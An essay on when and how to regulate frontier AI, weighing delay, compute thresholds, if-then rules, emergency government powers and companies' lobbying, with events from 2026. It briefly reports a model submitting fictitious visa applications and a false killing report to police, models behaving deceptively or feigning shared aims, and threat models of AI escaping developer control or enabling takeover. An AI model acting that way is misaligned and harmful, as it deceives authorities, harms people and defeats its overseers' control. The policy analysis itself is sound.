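Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. An example with invented figures shows when it justifies delay. Suppose Congress is considering a strict AI law. There is a 50% chance that the law addresses the danger that eventually appears, in which case it is worth $60 billion to society. Otherwise, it burdens harmless uses without addressing the real danger, at a net cost of $40 billion. In a year, everyone will know which is the case. If the law does address the danger, passing it a year late reduces its benefit by $15 billion.

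| | Law suits the danger | Law misses the danger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a permanent law now | +$60 billion | −$40 billion | +$10 billion |
| Wait a year and pass it only if it suits | +$45 billion | 0 | +$22.5 billion |
| Pass it now and repeal it after a year if it misses | +$60 billion | −$10 billion | +$25 billion |

A permanent law is better than no law, but waiting a year is better than either. Waiting loses its advantage if the delay costs more than $40 billion. For example, a delay that added a 1-in-200 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe would cost $50 billion on average. Waiting is also pointless if the year brings no useful information.

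A law that Congress can easily repeal is slightly better than waiting, because it also protects people during the first year. So the case for delay depends heavily on how hard laws are to undo. Ball's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested passing rules a little early and revising them every year, as technology companies do with their products. But he acknowledged that legislatures tend to pass a rule and then neglect it. Colorado did replace its 2024 AI Act within about two years, so repeal is possible, at least in a state under pressure from lawsuits.

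### Training compute, a measure that can age

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a typical language model, it is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. A model with 1 trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. Ball supported that law but thought compute thresholds would "age really poorly".

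Suppose legislators set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations because models of that size are the first that can help a novice make a dangerous virus. Better training methods then halve the compute needed for the same ability every year. After four years, a developer can build an equally dangerous model with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of the threshold, and the law doesn't cover it. Meanwhile, cheaper chips allow a company to train a weather-forecasting model above the threshold, and it has to file a safety plan even though the model is harmless.

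A new kind of model can also make a training-compute threshold less useful. In September 2024, about a month after the last amendments to SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. Part of such a model's ability comes from computation done after training, which the threshold doesn't count.

Still, before training starts, when there is no model to test, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use. A compute threshold can therefore work as a crude filter for deciding who must run tests, even if it measures danger badly. An agency could also update the threshold, if the law let the agency lower it as well as raise it. Ball would rather regulate companies according to their research spending. According to a summary of the interview by Wiblin, companies track this spending accurately because it is tax-deductible, and if anything are inclined to overstate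 it. But a spending threshold would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. These problems are a good reason not to fix a number permanently in law, but a weaker reason to impose no duty at all.

### Ball's reactive government

Ball said democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", because it responds to impulses that come from the people. He would bet his own money on his forecasts, but he didn't think 60 or 70 per cent confidence was enough to justify rules for everyone else. He also expected AGI to transform government itself, and saw little sense in extending ageing agencies to control AGI before anyone knew what new institutions were possible.

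Ball made exceptions for well-defined problems. Powerful enough quantum computers, for example, could break the encryption that now protects most communications, and governments have already set standards for stronger encryption. He put parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity in the same category. According to Wiblin's summary, he also supports transparency requirements and whistleblower protections because they would help in almost any future.

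Ball's claim about democracy works better as a description of how governments usually behave than as an argument for how they should. Voters can't react to a danger that companies haven't disclosed. Exit polls also suggest that the public had already reacted by November 2026, so by Ball's own account, a Congress that passed AI rules in 2027 would be responding to an existing public impulse.

### Cato and the power to shut down models

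In November 2026 the Cato Institute warned that a safety law could let the government shut down the models of companies it dislikes, or censor companies whose models produce content it objects to. Cato wanted a clear threshold for catastrophic risk, one designated agency, and a judge's approval before any shutdown, with faster review in emergencies. The government would have to prove its case, so that developers wouldn't have to "prove a negative".

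Events in 2026 make this worry reasonable. Anthropic said that US export-control restrictions halted access to two of its models on 12 June and that officials lifted the restrictions on 30 June (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*). In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders couldn't check whether officials were treating companies equally.

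But officials did all this without a new safety law from Congress. If Congress waits, officials keep that discretion, and the limits Cato proposes would require legislation. Cato's argument therefore supports narrow legislation now more than it supports delay.

### If-then rules

Legislators can write a rule now that imposes its costly duties only if a model shows a defined capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained it in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay the model. Transformer described a similar proposal from advocates of "evidence-based" AI policy, who want a blueprint that matches possible future conditions to policy responses.

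Karnofsky's main example is a rule about advice on chemical and biological weapons. The rule applies once a model reaches a capability he calls a tripwire. Here, the tripwire is the ability to give a malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon with perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. If it can't do both, it shouldn't deploy the model or even keep it.

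People who disagree about whether or when a capability will arrive can agree on such a rule, because those who expect it soon also expect the safeguards to apply soon, and those who think it will never arrive expect to pay for little more than testing. The rule also addresses much of Ball's complaint about compute, because it applies to what a model can do, regardless of how the developer built it.

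However, if-then rules need reliable tests. In the ideal test, novices would try to make and release a real weapon with the model's help, which would be unacceptable. Researchers can substitute a harmless pathogen and harmless versions of the hardest steps, but such trials are slow and expensive. Most tests instead use easier questions about biology or chemistry. A model that does badly on them probably can't replace an expert, but a good score doesn't prove that it can. Testers may also miss an ability because they used the wrong prompts, or credit the model with an ability it lacks because it had memorised the answers.

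Anthropic could not show from its biological tests that the risk was either low or high. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky called this a "grey zone" and admitted he had been wrong to imagine a single "risk line". He had also come to think that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had expected.

When it is unclear whether a model is dangerous, when a rule takes effect depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. If safeguards apply once a developer can no longer show that its model is safe, they will take effect early and sometimes prove unnecessary. If officials must first show that the model is dangerous, as Cato would require for a shutdown, the rule may have no effect for months while developers release stronger models. A compromise is to require cheap safeguards on weak evidence and order a halt only on strong evidence.

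Both sides also have to accept the trigger in advance. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn of 2026 would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. This trigger is clear, as Cato wanted, but it may come late, because a model that could teach a novice to make a weapon might not count as an imminent threat until somebody tried to make one. Under Karnofsky's rule, the model's ability alone would be enough.

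Someone also has to enforce the rule. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that voluntary commitments were unlikely to keep risks low and that regulation would eventually have to be stricter than companies' rules for themselves. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge in February 2026 is evidence for his view, although he supported the decision. Under Anthropic's draft bill, independent evaluators on a Commerce Department register would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent threat. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend a model. The developer would pay the evaluators, but their pay would not depend on their findings.

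The Commerce Department is poorly prepared for this work. Its AI testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in nine months. The centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Former officials also said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The White House accord of September 2026 did not create an enforcer either, because companies joined it voluntarily, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains.

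Even people who want the duties to apply later therefore have reason to build the testing and enforcement capacity now. In September 2024, Karnofsky thought policymakers might be able to base regulations on proven if-then commitments in as little as "two or so years". That period has passed, and the tests have been less conclusive than he had hoped.

### Waiting for evidence

Evidence of danger may arrive too late to be useful. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio pointed out that nobody knows when AGI will appear, while laws, regulatory bodies and treaties take years or even decades to set up. Illinois enacted its audit law in July 2026, but the first audits aren't due until 2028. If a government started only once the danger was plain, even a law passed quickly might take effect several generations of models later.

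Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, compared worrying about existential risk from AI to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". The comparison assumes that engineers will have decades between the first warning and the dangerous product, as they did with jets. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a forum post, replies that technology can advance suddenly. It suggests that AGI might be only a few months of training away if researchers made another discovery as important as the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models.

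How dangerous it is to wait depends on whether smaller incidents are likely to come before a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face was a serious warning but not a catastrophe, and similar incidents may occur before an AI system does irreparable damage. A biological attack might come with no such warning. Someone could therefore consistently want to wait for evidence before regulating AI agents, but not before requiring safeguards against biological weapons.

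Bengio also cites thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, as an example of a company profiting from a risk that others bore. In the United States, a regulator kept the drug off the market because she wasn't satisfied with the safety data. She could do so only because Congress had years earlier given her agency the power to withhold approval. Yet Congress strengthened the drug laws after the disaster, so the case also shows how reactive governments usually are.

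Another difficulty is that frontier developers hold much of the evidence. Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* notes that early in a technology's life, only the people closely involved in developing it may know its effects. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic told the authorities that its Claude model had submitted fictitious visa applications to the State Department and sent a false report of a killing to the Philadelphia police. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* says the company published a report but didn't give details of every agency involved. The White House said that reporting such incidents was "not optional", but named no penalty for failing to.

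Anthropic did come forward in this case. But if lawmakers wait for evidence while disclosure remains largely up to the companies, the companies have some control over when regulation begins. Mandatory incident reports and outside access to test results would reduce that control. They also fit the case for waiting, which depends on lawmakers learning more in the meantime.

### Sincere delay and serial postponement

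A company can sincerely believe it is too early to regulate, but one that never wants rules can also say "not yet" every year. One way to tell them apart is to ask what evidence would change the company's mind, and then see whether that evidence changes it. Ball opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53, and said o1-preview had convinced him that AI capabilities would rise quickly. That counts in his favour, although SB 53 also required less of developers, so supporting it took a smaller change of view than the two positions suggest.

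The same test works for companies. Anthropic does fairly well, since it accepted compulsory audits in Illinois at about the time Amodei had said stricter rules might make sense. OpenAI's record up to 2025 looks more like postponement, because Altman lost his enthusiasm for licensing just as he came to expect AGI soon.

A company that sincerely wants to wait should also support measures that help lawmakers learn in the meantime, such as incident reporting and better public testing. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the federal testing centre more money, according to the Associated Press. A company that asks for patience while seeking a long ban on state rules is harder to believe. The ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have stopped states from responding to whatever they learned in that time. A company is also less credible if its objections change whenever lawmakers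 satisfy them. Industry groups, for example, kept lobbying against SB 53 after Wiener had left out liability.

A company's response when a model reaches its trigger is the most revealing test, but also the hardest to interpret. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, another forum post, asks what people might have written in 2020 as grounds for a pause. It suggests models behaving deceptively or pretending to share human aims, and argues that models have now done these things or come close. Nobody had agreed to those triggers, and they are easy to choose in hindsight. But the exercise shows how a danger that once seemed a sufficient reason to stop can come to seem normal.

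Companies can also revise a trigger in good faith. Karnofsky says he pushed for Anthropic's new policy for about a year because the old one had design flaws. An outside observer can check whether a company ever tightens its rules when evidence of risk grows, or only loosens them when they become burdensome. It also matters whether the company will let someone else enforce the new trigger. GovAI worried that other developers would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Weakening them would be harder if the triggers were law.

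## The argument that regulation will matter less by the time of AGI

According to the mootness argument, regulation will have little effect by the time AGI exists, so present rules aren't worth the burden they impose. People who want to wait for better evidence, by contrast, assume that rules passed later will still work. A company that believed the mootness argument could expect the danger to grow and still resist regulation, because it would have to comply with laws that it thought would give little protection when protection mattered most.

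Someone might expect regulation to matter less by the time of AGI for at least five reasons. Laws may come too slowly, or governments may take emergency control and override ordinary rules. AGI may provide defences against its own dangers. The technology may spread beyond any regulator's reach, or its owners may become too powerful to regulate. These reasons have very different implications for what lawmakers should do now.

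### Who makes the argument

No current leader of a frontier developer seems to have made this argument in public. Outsiders could at most attribute it to the companies as a motive, and critics have suggested nearly the opposite. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, said OpenAI frames its calls for regulation to cover AGI or models above some threshold, which leaves out everything it already sells. A company with that strategy would be asking for rules that apply just when, if the argument is right, they would be useless.

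The closest first-hand statement of this argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 series of essays on superintelligence. In the fourth part, *The Project*, he wrote that regulation might suit a world in which AI developed slowly. He feared it "simply won't be up to the nature of the challenge" of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. He considered plans for licensing and safety standards well-intentioned but a category error. But he expected the government to take charge of the whole effort, and thought it had to.

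In 2026 company leaders mostly spoke as if rules would still matter. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman proposed a US-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries, companies and safety standards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that international coordination on AI "needs to become a top priority for governments" (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). Executives could privately doubt such statements, but there is no direct evidence that they do.

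### What a rule does before and after AGI

The argument that a rule will have no effect once AGI exists is also not enough to justify opposing it now. A company still has to show that the rule would do more harm than good before then.

Much depends on the later period, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose the risk from AI is 1 unit in the first period, 3 in the second and 10 in the third, when AGI arrives. Suppose also that a rule passed now removes 50 per cent of the risk in the first period, 40 per cent in the second and only 10 per cent in the third.

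| | First period | Second period | Third period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without the rule | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| Risk averted by the rule | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Risk averted if the rule is useless in the third period | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Risk averted if early practice raises the last share to 30 per cent | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.7 |

In the second row, the rule becomes much less effective over time, but it averts twice as much risk in the third period as in the first because the total risk has grown so much. A rule can therefore matter more while becoming less effective. Even if the rule eventually becomes useless, it averts 1.7 units of risk before then, or 63 per cent of the original benefit.

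Whether the mootness argument changes the decision depends on the rule's cost. If the cost is equivalent to 1 unit of risk, the rule is worth passing in every row. If it is 3 units, the rule is not worth passing even when it keeps some force in the third period, unless early practice improves it. Whether the rule keeps its 10 per cent or loses it matters only if the cost is between 1.7 and 2.7 units.

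The last row assumes that practice makes the rule better. Auditors who have examined several generations of models should know which records to ask for, and officials who have handled small incidents should respond faster to a large one. But an early rule can also prevent a better one. Suppose lawmakers would otherwise wait and pass a rule that removed 30 per cent of the risk in the third period. That rule alone would avert 3 units, slightly more than the 2.7 from the weak early rule. If passing the weak rule persuaded Congress that it had dealt with AI, the early start would do harm overall. This is a serious objection to a weak federal law that overrides the states, but less so to a state law that Congress can later replace.

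### Laws that come too late

Anthropic argues for rules partly because lawmaking is slow. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the policymaking process "was built for a slower world" and proposes a framework ranging from transparency and independent evaluation to government power to block dangerous deployments.

How late laws will be depends on when AGI arrives. Altman said in 2025 that it would probably come before January 2029, while slower forecasts extend to 2050 or beyond. The table shows how much experience regulators would have with each main duty by those two dates.

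| Duty | Enacted | Applies from | Experience by January 2029 | Experience by January 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 2024 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | About 3.5 years | About 24.5 years |
| California's SB 53, safety frameworks | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 years | 24 years |
| New York's RAISE Act, safety frameworks | December 2025 | January 2027 | 2 years | 23 years |
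| Illinois's SB 315, outside audits | July 2026 | 2028 | 1 year at most | 22 years at most |

If Altman's forecast is right, Illinois's auditors will have time for about one round of work before AGI. A new federal law would be no faster. If the FRONTIER Act passed in mid-2027, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the act's main requirements, so they would be ready around the end of that year at the earliest. Companies would then have about a year to comply. California took nearly two years to get from SB 1047 to the first duties under its weaker successor. At that pace, a Congress that started from nothing in January 2027 would reach the same point around the end of 2028.

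The argument that slow lawmaking will make regulation moot by the time of AGI depends on AGI being close. If AGI arrives in 2050, regulators would have two decades to learn, and legislators could amend the laws many times. If AGI is close, the argument is a fair reason not to rely on laws that nobody has drafted, but a poor reason to oppose a bill that is ready to sign. Further delay would only make the problem worse, and the protection lost by waiting would be more urgent.

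Events may move too fast even for a law already in force. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines a year in which the situation changes every week. The developers' safety measurements look ambiguous, and someone has to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. Meanwhile, intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. A legislature can't make that decision in advance, but it can specify who will make it and what test results they must see, and give them the legal power to act.

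### Emergency control by governments

Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would run "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thought the developers and cloud companies might form a joint venture under defence contracts, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon. The companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and he didn't expect outright nationalisation. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought only the state could protect the models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should have sole command of what would be a powerful weapon.

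His main precedent was Covid-19. In late February 2020 hardly any officials took the disease seriously, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP. He expected a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system that helps novices make biological weapons, to produce a similar reaction. If he is right, a company might think today's reporting duties will soon be irrelevant.

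Aschenbrenner's other precedent shows what can happen when a government starts unprepared. After Albert Einstein warned the president about atomic bombs in 1939, the government set up a committee, which took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000. The full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941. Aschenbrenner said the government would again be very late and clumsy. A government that took over AI development in a crisis would need to know which developers had dangerous models and how well their safeguards worked. Audits and incident reports would provide some of that knowledge, so this version of the argument supports passing reporting rules now, along with a clear law on emergency powers. A takeover would also be a very heavy form of regulation, so it would increase the government's power over AI, whatever happened to the earlier laws.

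By December 2026 the developers were still separate private companies, and no national project had begun. But the government had shown it would intervene suddenly.

### The order against Fable

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Fable was the public version, and Mythos was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed for selected users. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Rozenshtein wrote that officials had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

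The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, confidentially and without public consultation, that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the legal backing for the order "appears novel and uncertain". Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company releases the technology itself. Fable users see the model's answers, not its weights or code. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It also cited a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the order to foreigners from all countries. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the department's reading of the rules.

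A supporter of the order could answer that access does let some of the technology leak. Foreign developers can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, and Anthropic has itself complained of this. But in January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein took as a sign that lawmakers doubted whether existing law covered it.

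The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases. Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that it wasn't clear which officials had learned of the flaw, how serious it was, or how specific their demand had been.

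The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). According to 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. Officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

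The episode supports the prediction that governments will take emergency control, at least over releases. In its newsletter *AISN #75*, the Center for AI Safety expected such interventions to become more frequent as models grew more powerful. It also suggested that a government willing to block a model over its hacking abilities might forbid other hazardous activities, such as fully automating AI research.

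But the order is also evidence against the mootness argument. Officials could act within hours because Congress had passed an export control law in 2018, long before anyone had built such a model. That law was written for other purposes and fit the case poorly. It reached Fable only through a disputed definition of "export", and it required no published evidence or hearing before the shutdown. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) pointed out that the United States still had no clear answer on who should decide to stop a model, or on what evidence. Congress could have settled both questions beforehand.

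The order did little about loss of control. By Anthropic's account, it restricted who could use two finished models but left the company free to train new ones. Emergency powers could prevent a model from escaping during testing only if they covered work inside the laboratory and officials had reliable information about that work.

### Defences built with AGI

A more hopeful version of the argument is that AGI will protect people better than regulation can. Aschenbrenner wanted to use superintelligence to strengthen the computer systems that run vital services, build defences against biological attack, and shut down other developers' rogue systems. If this works, a careful developer would make everyone safer sooner by building such a system earlier.

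This version can identify a harm from regulating now, which the mootness argument otherwise lacks, because a rule that delays AGI also delays the defences. If the delay makes the third period in the earlier illustration more dangerous, the rule still removes 10 per cent of that period's risk, but from a larger total. If the risk in that period rises from 10 to 13 units, the rule has no net benefit, and any larger rise makes it harmful. So an opponent of such a rule has to believe that delay would increase the third period's risk by more than 30 per cent.

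A long pause might do that, particularly if less careful developers carried on, but a duty to publish a safety plan almost certainly wouldn't. The Fable order falls in between. Anthropic said security staff used the same kind of capability every day to find and fix software flaws, so an order meant to keep Fable from attackers also took it from defenders.

Defences also take time to deploy, while an attacker needs to find only one unprotected target. A model may find a software flaw in minutes, but every organisation that runs the software still has to install the fix. A vaccine designed by an AI system would still have to be tested and manufactured. These delays are a reason to give defenders a new model before the general public, which OpenAI's restriction to vetted partners would allow. A legal requirement for such staged releases might make defence with AGI more likely to succeed.

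This plan works least well against loss of control, because the defenders would have to trust a system much like the one they feared. Aschenbrenner gave the problem of reliably controlling such systems as one reason the government had to be involved, and he didn't assume that a private company's AGI would solve it for everyone.

### Capability beyond a regulator's reach

Rules for a handful of developers may also become irrelevant if many other people can build or run dangerous models. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, examined this possibility at length in *The Closing Window* (2026). He asked whether governments that became convinced of the danger would still be able to stop AI development, and identified 15 ways they could lose that ability.

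He starts from a plan under which governments would ban training above a certain amount of computing power and keep all large groups of AI chips in data centres that inspectors could monitor. They would also restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, and China and the United States would check each other's compliance. People could keep using existing models. The plan relies on training needing far more chips than use does. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of a few chips can then run it.

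Barnett thinks several trends will make the plan harder to enforce. Smugglers are spreading chips to places where governments can't find them, and developers are learning to train one model across many separate sites. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, with estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a dangerous model takes 50,000 chips to train today, a developer could train it in the same time with about 620 chips after four years at the slow rate, or 14 after two years at the fast rate. Inspectors could plausibly find a building with 620 of these chips, but 14 would fit in an ordinary office.

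A finished model is even harder to contain. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to another country that every copy has been deleted. The Fable order worked because Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers and could switch off access. The order would have had almost no effect if Anthropic had published the weights.

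Barnett sees this as a reason to regulate sooner rather than give up on regulation. He considers five of the 15 developments almost impossible to reverse, including more efficient training methods and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Since nobody knows in advance where the point of no return is, he wants governments to act before the danger is clear. He wants them to track AI chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, and develop ways to tell whether a data centre is training a model or only running one. He also wants them to require reports on capabilities and incidents, and to protect whistleblowers.

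Barnett says these steps would cost relatively little today, which seems right for reports and research but less clear for some of his other proposals. He would require new chips to constantly report their location to function, and would discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power instead. Chip makers and smaller developers would bear those costs immediately. His plan also requires the United States and China to accept intrusive inspections. He cites the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow as a precedent, but admits that today's leaders are unlikely to agree.

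Even if dangerous models eventually spread, early rules for frontier developers could delay that spread. The first such model will probably need the largest clusters, which few companies own, and officials can supervise those companies before cheaper copies appear. The state laws passed so far would only partly achieve this, because a company can still publish its weights without an agency's approval. Someone who expects capability to spread should therefore want stronger rules soon, covering both training and the release of weights.

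### Owners too powerful to regulate

The last version of the argument is that AI companies may gain enough political power to escape regulation. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner thought it "quite plausible" that the head of a private company with superintelligence could overthrow the US government. A company wouldn't need to overthrow the government to escape regulation. It might have more money than its opponents and better arguments, written by its own models. Barnett mentions one documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that tried to discredit its critics.

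Barnett nonetheless classes company influence as reversible, unlike the spread of models and training methods. The events of 2026 mostly support him. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models off the market with one letter, and in November voters elected a Congress more willing to regulate, despite heavy spending by the industry's allies. Neither would be likely in a country that had lost control of its AI companies. But these events are weak evidence of what a company with superintelligence could do. Barnett also thinks company influence can worsen a less reversible problem, society's dependence on AI.

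The Fable order's short life may be a sign of that dependence. Anthropic had made the model available to hundreds of millions of people, and some businesses had built it into their products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned clients that their services might be interrupted even if they had no foreign staff. Rozenshtein wrote that the government also wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Officials got concessions from Anthropic before they gave way, but a similar order would be harder to sustain if hospitals or banks relied on the model.

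If regulation will fail because companies are becoming too powerful, the public should want it sooner, while governments can still impose it. Some early rules might also slow governments' loss of control over the companies. For example, outside auditors and protected whistleblowers would make it harder for a company to hide how capable its internal systems are.

For a company that wanted to escape oversight, however, the same forecast would be a reason to delay regulation. It would only have to hold off strict rules until it was strong enough to ignore them, so even a few years' delay could be worth a lot of lobbying. This would explain why a company would oppose rules it expected to become moot, since they would still work in the meantime. The ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have suited such a strategy. But a company that merely disliked state regulation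 would also have had reason to support the ban, and no public document shows that any developer was trying to delay rules until it could ignore them.

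## Why companies that opposed rules began to ask for them

In 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for binding rules, Anthropic asked for much stricter ones than it had before, and the head of Google DeepMind proposed a new standards body. A company that hoped to outgrow regulation would have little reason to ask for binding rules in the meantime. The details of each proposal still matter for judging motives, because a company can ask for regulation in general and resist any rule that would let someone stop its models.

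### Anthropic's proposals, June to November

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why his company had so far asked for little more than transparency. In 2023 and 2024 it already thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own. But it didn't know what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real danger. Amodei said Anthropic had run into this problem with its own safety policy. He wrote that if a list of requirements is fixed, the ones that matter very little could easily take up 95 per cent of the compliance work.

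He now thought the evidence of danger was undeniable, mainly because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. He wanted rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs before airlines may use them.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) applied this idea to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These developers would test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. The government could block or deter a dangerous release, but the framework left open how much discretion the government should have. Under one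 option, it could act only by suing over listed violations, such as a missing report or a finding of significant catastrophic risk.

Anthropic also set strict terms for preemption. It said Congress should override state law only if the federal regime was at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework, and only for the functions that the regime covered. Under these terms, obeying federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits.

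The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October let a judge suspend a model only over an imminent threat to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. American bills commonly use similar thresholds, defining catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths and over $1 billion in damage, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But California's SB 53 uses such numbers to define the risks a developer must plan for, and Anthropic's draft uses them to decide when anyone may stop a model. The draft's conditions for suspension also leave out automated research, the fourth danger in the June framework.

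Anthropic's draft bill would override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Those three subjects make up most of the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic said the draft represented its June framework, but the draft probably did not meet the framework's condition for overriding state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

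On 30 November Amodei published another outline. Its main elements, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, include risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, and government authority to block unsafe models. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further "in most areas" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). That would leave states more freedom than the October draft, although the phrase "most areas" could still allow federal law to override some state rules.

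### OpenAI's request and its speed limits

On 9 September, OpenAI asked for common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity, incident reports and shared measures of how far AI is automating AI research, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). These duties would apply to a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories. Lehane didn't make preemption a condition. He wrote that until Congress acted, states should keep passing similar laws, which Congress could later turn into a national law.

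Lehane did not name an agency that could block a model. He relied on OpenAI's June blueprint, which would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre evaluate models and recommend changes but not approve or block them, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. This secondary account gets the centre's name wrong, so it needs checking against the blueprint. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the blueprint's most important duties, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods that don't yet exist.

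The four California bills that OpenAI endorsed that day have different aims. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. SB 1119 concerns children's use of companion chatbots. AB 1864 would require companies that make synthetic genes to follow federal screening standards, so its costs would fall outside the AI industry.

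OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the four bills, because the legislature had already passed them and only the governor could still stop them. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Newsom had signed two of them the day before, though Lehane described all four as still on their way to him. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills in the past, and NDTV said the company had lobbied against some.

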